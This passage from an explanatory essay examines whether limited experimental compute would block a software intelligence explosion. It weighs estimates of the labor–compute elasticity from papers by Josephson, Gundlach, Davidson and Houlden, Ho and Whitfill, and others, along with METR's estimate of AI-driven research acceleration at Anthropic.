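Skeptics can use the frontier-experiments estimate almost as it stands. If σ is 0 and a company already has enough staff to make full use of its experiments, a million extra AI researchers add nothing to research effort. Progress continues as fast as the experiments allow and slows as ideas get harder to find. People who expect an explosion mostly accept this arithmetic, but they doubt that useful experiments have to be near frontier size, or that a fixed number of chips means a fixed number of experiments.

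### Do important algorithms need large experiments?

To look for an answer, Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted past advances in language models into two groups in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them.

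The team then added several advances to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They measured how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without each one. Three compute-independent advances (a way to stabilize training, a way to encode word order and a faster way to compute attention) together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Published gains from compute-dependent advances are 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson guesses that such advances account for about 99% of the total gain so far. Multi-query attention, a compute-dependent advance that saves memory, looked unimportant in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare. Many large models now use it.

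This is weaker support for the skeptics than the 99% suggests. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and its derivatives. The team ran its tests at a single small scale and left out techniques applied after the main training run. The categories also describe the scale at which an advance helps, which may differ from how much compute its inventors needed. Experiments that were large in 2017 are small by today's standards. If the necessary size stays the same in absolute terms, a fixed stock of chips can run plenty of them, so the skeptics' argument depends on that size continuing to grow with frontier training runs.

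Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic attempt by retraining older architectures with and without individual innovations. As Tadepalli reports, they accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues accept the result but suggest it may have arisen because developers were scaling up compute and so looked for algorithms that suit large scales. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

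### What if experiments get cheaper too?

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion assume that better algorithms multiply the number of AI researchers while research compute stays fixed. A reader of their forum post objected that doubling software efficiency should double both inputs, since the same chips could run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The Forethought note had made the same argument a few months earlier.

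Write L₀ for the number of AI researchers that the chips could run if algorithm quality A were 1. Research effort is then F(AK, AL₀). Because F has constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies effort by A:

F(AK, AL₀) = A × F(K, L₀)

Putting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = θ × A^(φ + λ) × F(K, L₀)^λ

Only A changes over time, so an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, whatever σ is. (The reader's version, φ > 0, is the same condition without the discount for parallel work.) In the earlier example with φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.6, ten doublings of algorithm quality would take 4.2 months instead of 25, even if labor and compute are complements.

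Whitfill accepted this reasoning for the compute specification, and the adjusted estimate of 0.89 is based on it. The assumption that produces this figure also removes σ from the explosion condition, so the figure does not count against an explosion, even though it appears to.

The argument assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, because experiments mostly consist of training models, while AI research labor mostly consists of running them. Whitfill worked out the conditions for an explosion if each kind has its own difficulty parameter, φ_exp for experiments and φ_cog for cognitive labor. If σ is below 1, the slower kind limits progress, so φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ must both exceed 1, unless φ_cog exceeds 1 by itself. If σ is above 1, either sum exceeding 1 is enough.

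Suppose λ is 0.6, φ_cog is 0.75 and φ_exp is 0.3. Then λ + φ_cog is 1.35 and λ + φ_exp is 0.9, so there is an explosion if labor and compute are substitutes but not if they are complements. If both sums were above 1, there would be an explosion either way. Whitfill said this had changed his view of how much σ matters.

None of this helps in the frontier-experiments specification, because A cancels out of the number of experiments. Whitfill suggested that a company might get around this by no longer enlarging its models. It could then train models of the same capability with less and less compute, and its experiments would need less compute too. At first, this kind of intelligence explosion would produce more AI researchers but not smarter ones. The reader thought a company could do this for a while and then set its huge workforce to developing superintelligence. That would work only if lessons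 from the smaller experiments carried over to larger models.

### Scarcer experiments and better researchers

The Forethought note also gives a historical argument against treating frontier experiments as the bottleneck. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson saw no sign that it had.

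It would be hard to explain this with σ at 0, because no amount of hiring could have made up for the lost experiments.

 

Whether progress held steady is less certain. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak, because researchers have only an average growth rate. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to spot compute-dependent advances without constant runs at frontier scale. Josephson thus concedes that experiments can be well below frontier size. But these experiments have been growing along with the stock of chips, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion.

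Davidson also objects that estimates of σ based on headcounts describe what happens when a company hires more people, while AI systems doing research might also be smarter or think faster. The Forethought note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A forum reader raised the same problem with Whitfill and Wu's estimate, adding that AI companies can't buy much extra speed or ability for their staff. Whitfill agreed that the model treats all labor as identical.

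Greater ability raises the ceiling on progress only if it lets researchers learn more from each experiment, not if a brilliant researcher simply counts as ten ordinary ones. It probably does this to some extent, but we can't tell how much from a survey of guesses.

Davidson also notes that economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might do that in days or weeks. He defined a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, and overall he put the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%.

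### Two analyses that both set σ to 1

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI article both use the Cobb–Douglas case, in which progress accelerates after AI takes over the research if the returns to research exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of these returns is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance of acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 1.

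| Step | Davidson and Houlden | Ho and Whitfill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate | 1.4 (computer vision) | 1.26 (computer vision), 1.89 (language models) |
| More capable models, not just more copies | × 2 | none |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45, giving about 4 | none |
| Experimental compute stops growing | down to 3 | ÷ 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | down to 1.7 | none |
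| Returns get worse by 2030 | down to 1.2 | none |
| Result | 1.2 | 0.42 and 0.63 |

Ho and Whitfill divide by three because, with compute fixed, only labor's weight in research effort counts, and they put that weight at about one third. They infer it from spending, guessing that compute accounts for 59–75% of research budgets. This again assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, an assumption Kwa doubted.

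Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller cut to account for fixed experimental compute, from 4 to 3. One reason they give is that the number of near-frontier experiments had not been growing, so research would lose less when compute stopped growing. Skeptics also cite the scarcity of frontier experiments but draw the opposite conclusion.

Davidson and Houlden's downward steps together divide the estimate by about 3.3, slightly more than Ho and Whitfill's single division by 3. Their final estimate is higher because they also take two upward steps, which together multiply it by 2.9. Applying those upward steps to Ho and Whitfill's computer-vision estimate before dividing by 3 gives 1.2, the same as Davidson and Houlden's median. So the two analyses mainly disagree about how much a gain in training efficiency is worth to research. Davidson and Houlden base the factor of 2 on small machine learning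 experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. When they count only efficiency gains, they get returns of 1 to 2 before any downward steps, which would fall to about 0.3 to 0.6 with those steps included.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a direct calculation from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In natural logs per year, compute grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and training efficiency by 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on staff, research effort grew by 1.15. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives returns of about 0.96 before the cut for fixed compute and 0.3 after it.

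The choice of σ matters even before the feedback loop starts. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their Cobb–Douglas model, which sets σ to 1, having more researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold and faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. If σ were 0, and staff and experiments were already in balance, there would be no speed-up. Davidson and Houlden call σ = 1 an important assumption and link to Whitfill and Wu's forum post for discussion, but keep it.

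### How later papers use the estimate

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. They still list the paper among the best evidence against acceleration because it suggests that more cognitive labor may require more experimental compute.

Their own calibration does not use σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI, which is about 9% a point over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. The calculation describes the feedback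 loop as it is now. With a low σ, the productivity gain per point would shrink as AI labor became abundant relative to experimental compute, so passing 15% would not guarantee staying above it.

Tadepalli uses the frontier-experiments estimate to set the bottom of his range for σ, which runs from 0 to 0.83. The compute estimate of 2.58 doesn't affect the range because his model only allows values below 1. He acknowledges that the evidence is indirect, because his σ describes substitution between AI labor and human labor, while Whitfill and Wu's describes substitution between research compute and human labor. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. His model leaves out experimental compute, so the 2% figure is not evidence that experimental compute is unimportant.

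### Why faster progress at Anthropic does not reveal σ

In November 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

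If AI labor is already speeding up research, it may seem that compute can't be much of a bottleneck. But a software intelligence explosion has to run on fixed compute, and AI companies' compute is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. An invented example shows why this hides σ. Suppose that labor and compute start in balance with equal weights, and labor then grows fourfold:

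| Research effort, relative to the start | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute grows threefold | 3.00 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Compute stays fixed | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

With growing compute, the most pessimistic and most optimistic values of σ give nearly the same result. METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish them, since other reasonable analyses put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't do much better with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

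### Experiments on the bottleneck itself

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Without random assignment, companies may give more compute to better researchers, which would bias the comparison. Varying compute alone would show how much compute matters at current staffing levels, but σ depends on how that changes as labor becomes more abundant, so the experiment would have to vary labor too. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed data from an experiment that randomizes both among the data they wanted. They warned that the experiment would be expensive and suggested replacing human labor with AI labor to reduce the cost.

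Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If most of them do, small experiments can substitute for large ones, and the compute specification becomes more believable. Gundlach and colleagues' retraining study comes close to this, but they extrapolated their results to frontier scale. Testing directly at that scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organizations outside the leading AI companies can afford.
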